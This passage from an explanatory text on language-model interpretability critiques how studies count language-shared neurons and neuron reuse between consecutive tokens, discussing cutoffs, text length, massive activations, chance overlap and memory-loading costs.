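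Some of these groups are very small, such as the Qwen group at 7 billion parameters, which has three models. Three models would fall in the same order on two unrelated quantities one time in six, so a high correlation within such a group is weak evidence. The trend across several families makes a coincidence less likely, but newer models also differ in many other ways.

The ratio is also sensitive to the cutoff σ, for which the paper gives no value. If tokens A and B were one-token texts in two languages, a cutoff of 0.5 on the output norm would give two shared neurons and one exclusive neuron in each language, a ratio of 2. A cutoff of 0.1 would give four shared neurons and an average of one exclusive neuron, a ratio of 4. At 0.01, all eight neurons would be shared and the ratio would be undefined. If a newer model had larger outputs than an older one, the same σ would count more neurons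 as active, and the ratio could change even if both models handled languages the same way.

Text length could have a similar effect. If a neuron's product is the same on every token, the formula gives twice the value for a sentence with four times as many tokens. Models often split Thai and Swahili into more tokens than English, so more neurons could pass the threshold in those languages. Newer models with larger vocabularies may split languages more evenly, which could raise the ratio by itself. Dividing by the square root of the number of tokens would remove most of the dependence on length.

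Chen and colleagues also compared the damage from removing shared and exclusive neurons. In older models such as Llama 1 and Qwen1.5, removing either kind had about the same effect per neuron. In Qwen2.5, removing the shared neurons raised perplexity far more, often by several orders of magnitude. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that shared neurons in recent models have taken on abstract functions that don't depend on any language.

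Massive activations are another possible explanation. One is enough to make the formula's value very large for a whole sentence, so the few early neurons that produce them on first tokens would probably pass the threshold on every sentence in every language. Removing these neurons could disrupt the model in all six languages even if they play no part in abstract thought. Repeating the selection without the first token would show how much of the effect depends on these neurons.

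The best evidence that shared and exclusive neurons differ comes from training them separately. Chen and colleagues trained only the shared neurons, only the exclusive ones, or a random group of the same size on general text in several languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the exclusive neurons raised the average score on school mathematics in five languages by 4.0 points, while training random neurons lowered it by 0.6. In Llama 3.2 3B, training the shared neurons helped more, raising the score by 5.7 points compared with 3.6 for the exclusive ones. So the rule selects neurons that are unusually useful to train. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value of the ratio, but it is narrower than the claim that the shared neurons carry out abstract thought.

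### From one token to the next

Reuse between consecutive tokens matters mainly for speed, because a program doesn't have to reload neurons that are already in fast memory. Zhang and colleagues compared models with different activation functions, using a cutoff on output norm. They report that models with ReLU and squared ReLU tend to activate similar neurons on consecutive tokens and are better suited to avoiding reloads than models with SwiGLU or ReGLU.

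A natural measure of reuse is the share of a token's active neurons that were also active on the previous token. Between tokens A and B, this share is 3/4 under the gate rule, 2/3 with a cutoff of 0.5 on the absolute product, and 1/2 when only the top two products count as active. If all neurons fired at the same rate and independently on each token, the expected share would equal the activation ratio, so a model with 10% of its neurons active would reuse an average of 10% of those active neurons by chance.

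Unequal rates raise this share as well. In the earlier example where 10% of neurons are active on 90% of tokens, about 81% of the neurons active on one token would also be active on the next, even if the tokens were unrelated. The source of the reuse affects memory management because a program can keep neurons that are active everywhere in fast memory permanently, but has to replace those that suit a particular passage when the subject changes.

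Comparisons between activation functions also need equal activation ratios. At the same CETT, SwiGLU models have more active neurons than squared ReLU models, so their chance overlap is higher. If the researchers set the cutoffs by CETT, the comparison favors SwiGLU, so a higher score for squared ReLU would be more convincing. If they chose them for equal sparsity, the scores are directly comparable, apart from differences in how evenly the neurons fire.

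High reuse doesn't necessarily mean less loading. The share of the layer that a program must load for each new token is

activation ratio × (1 − share reused)

A model with 20% of its neurons active and 80% of those reused loads 4% of the layer, which is more than the 3% loaded by a model with 3% active and no reuse. Zhang and colleagues say that a squared ReLU model can cut data transfer for feedforward weights by 92%. If the comparison is with loading every neuron, sparsity of about 90% would account for most of that reduction before any reuse between tokens.
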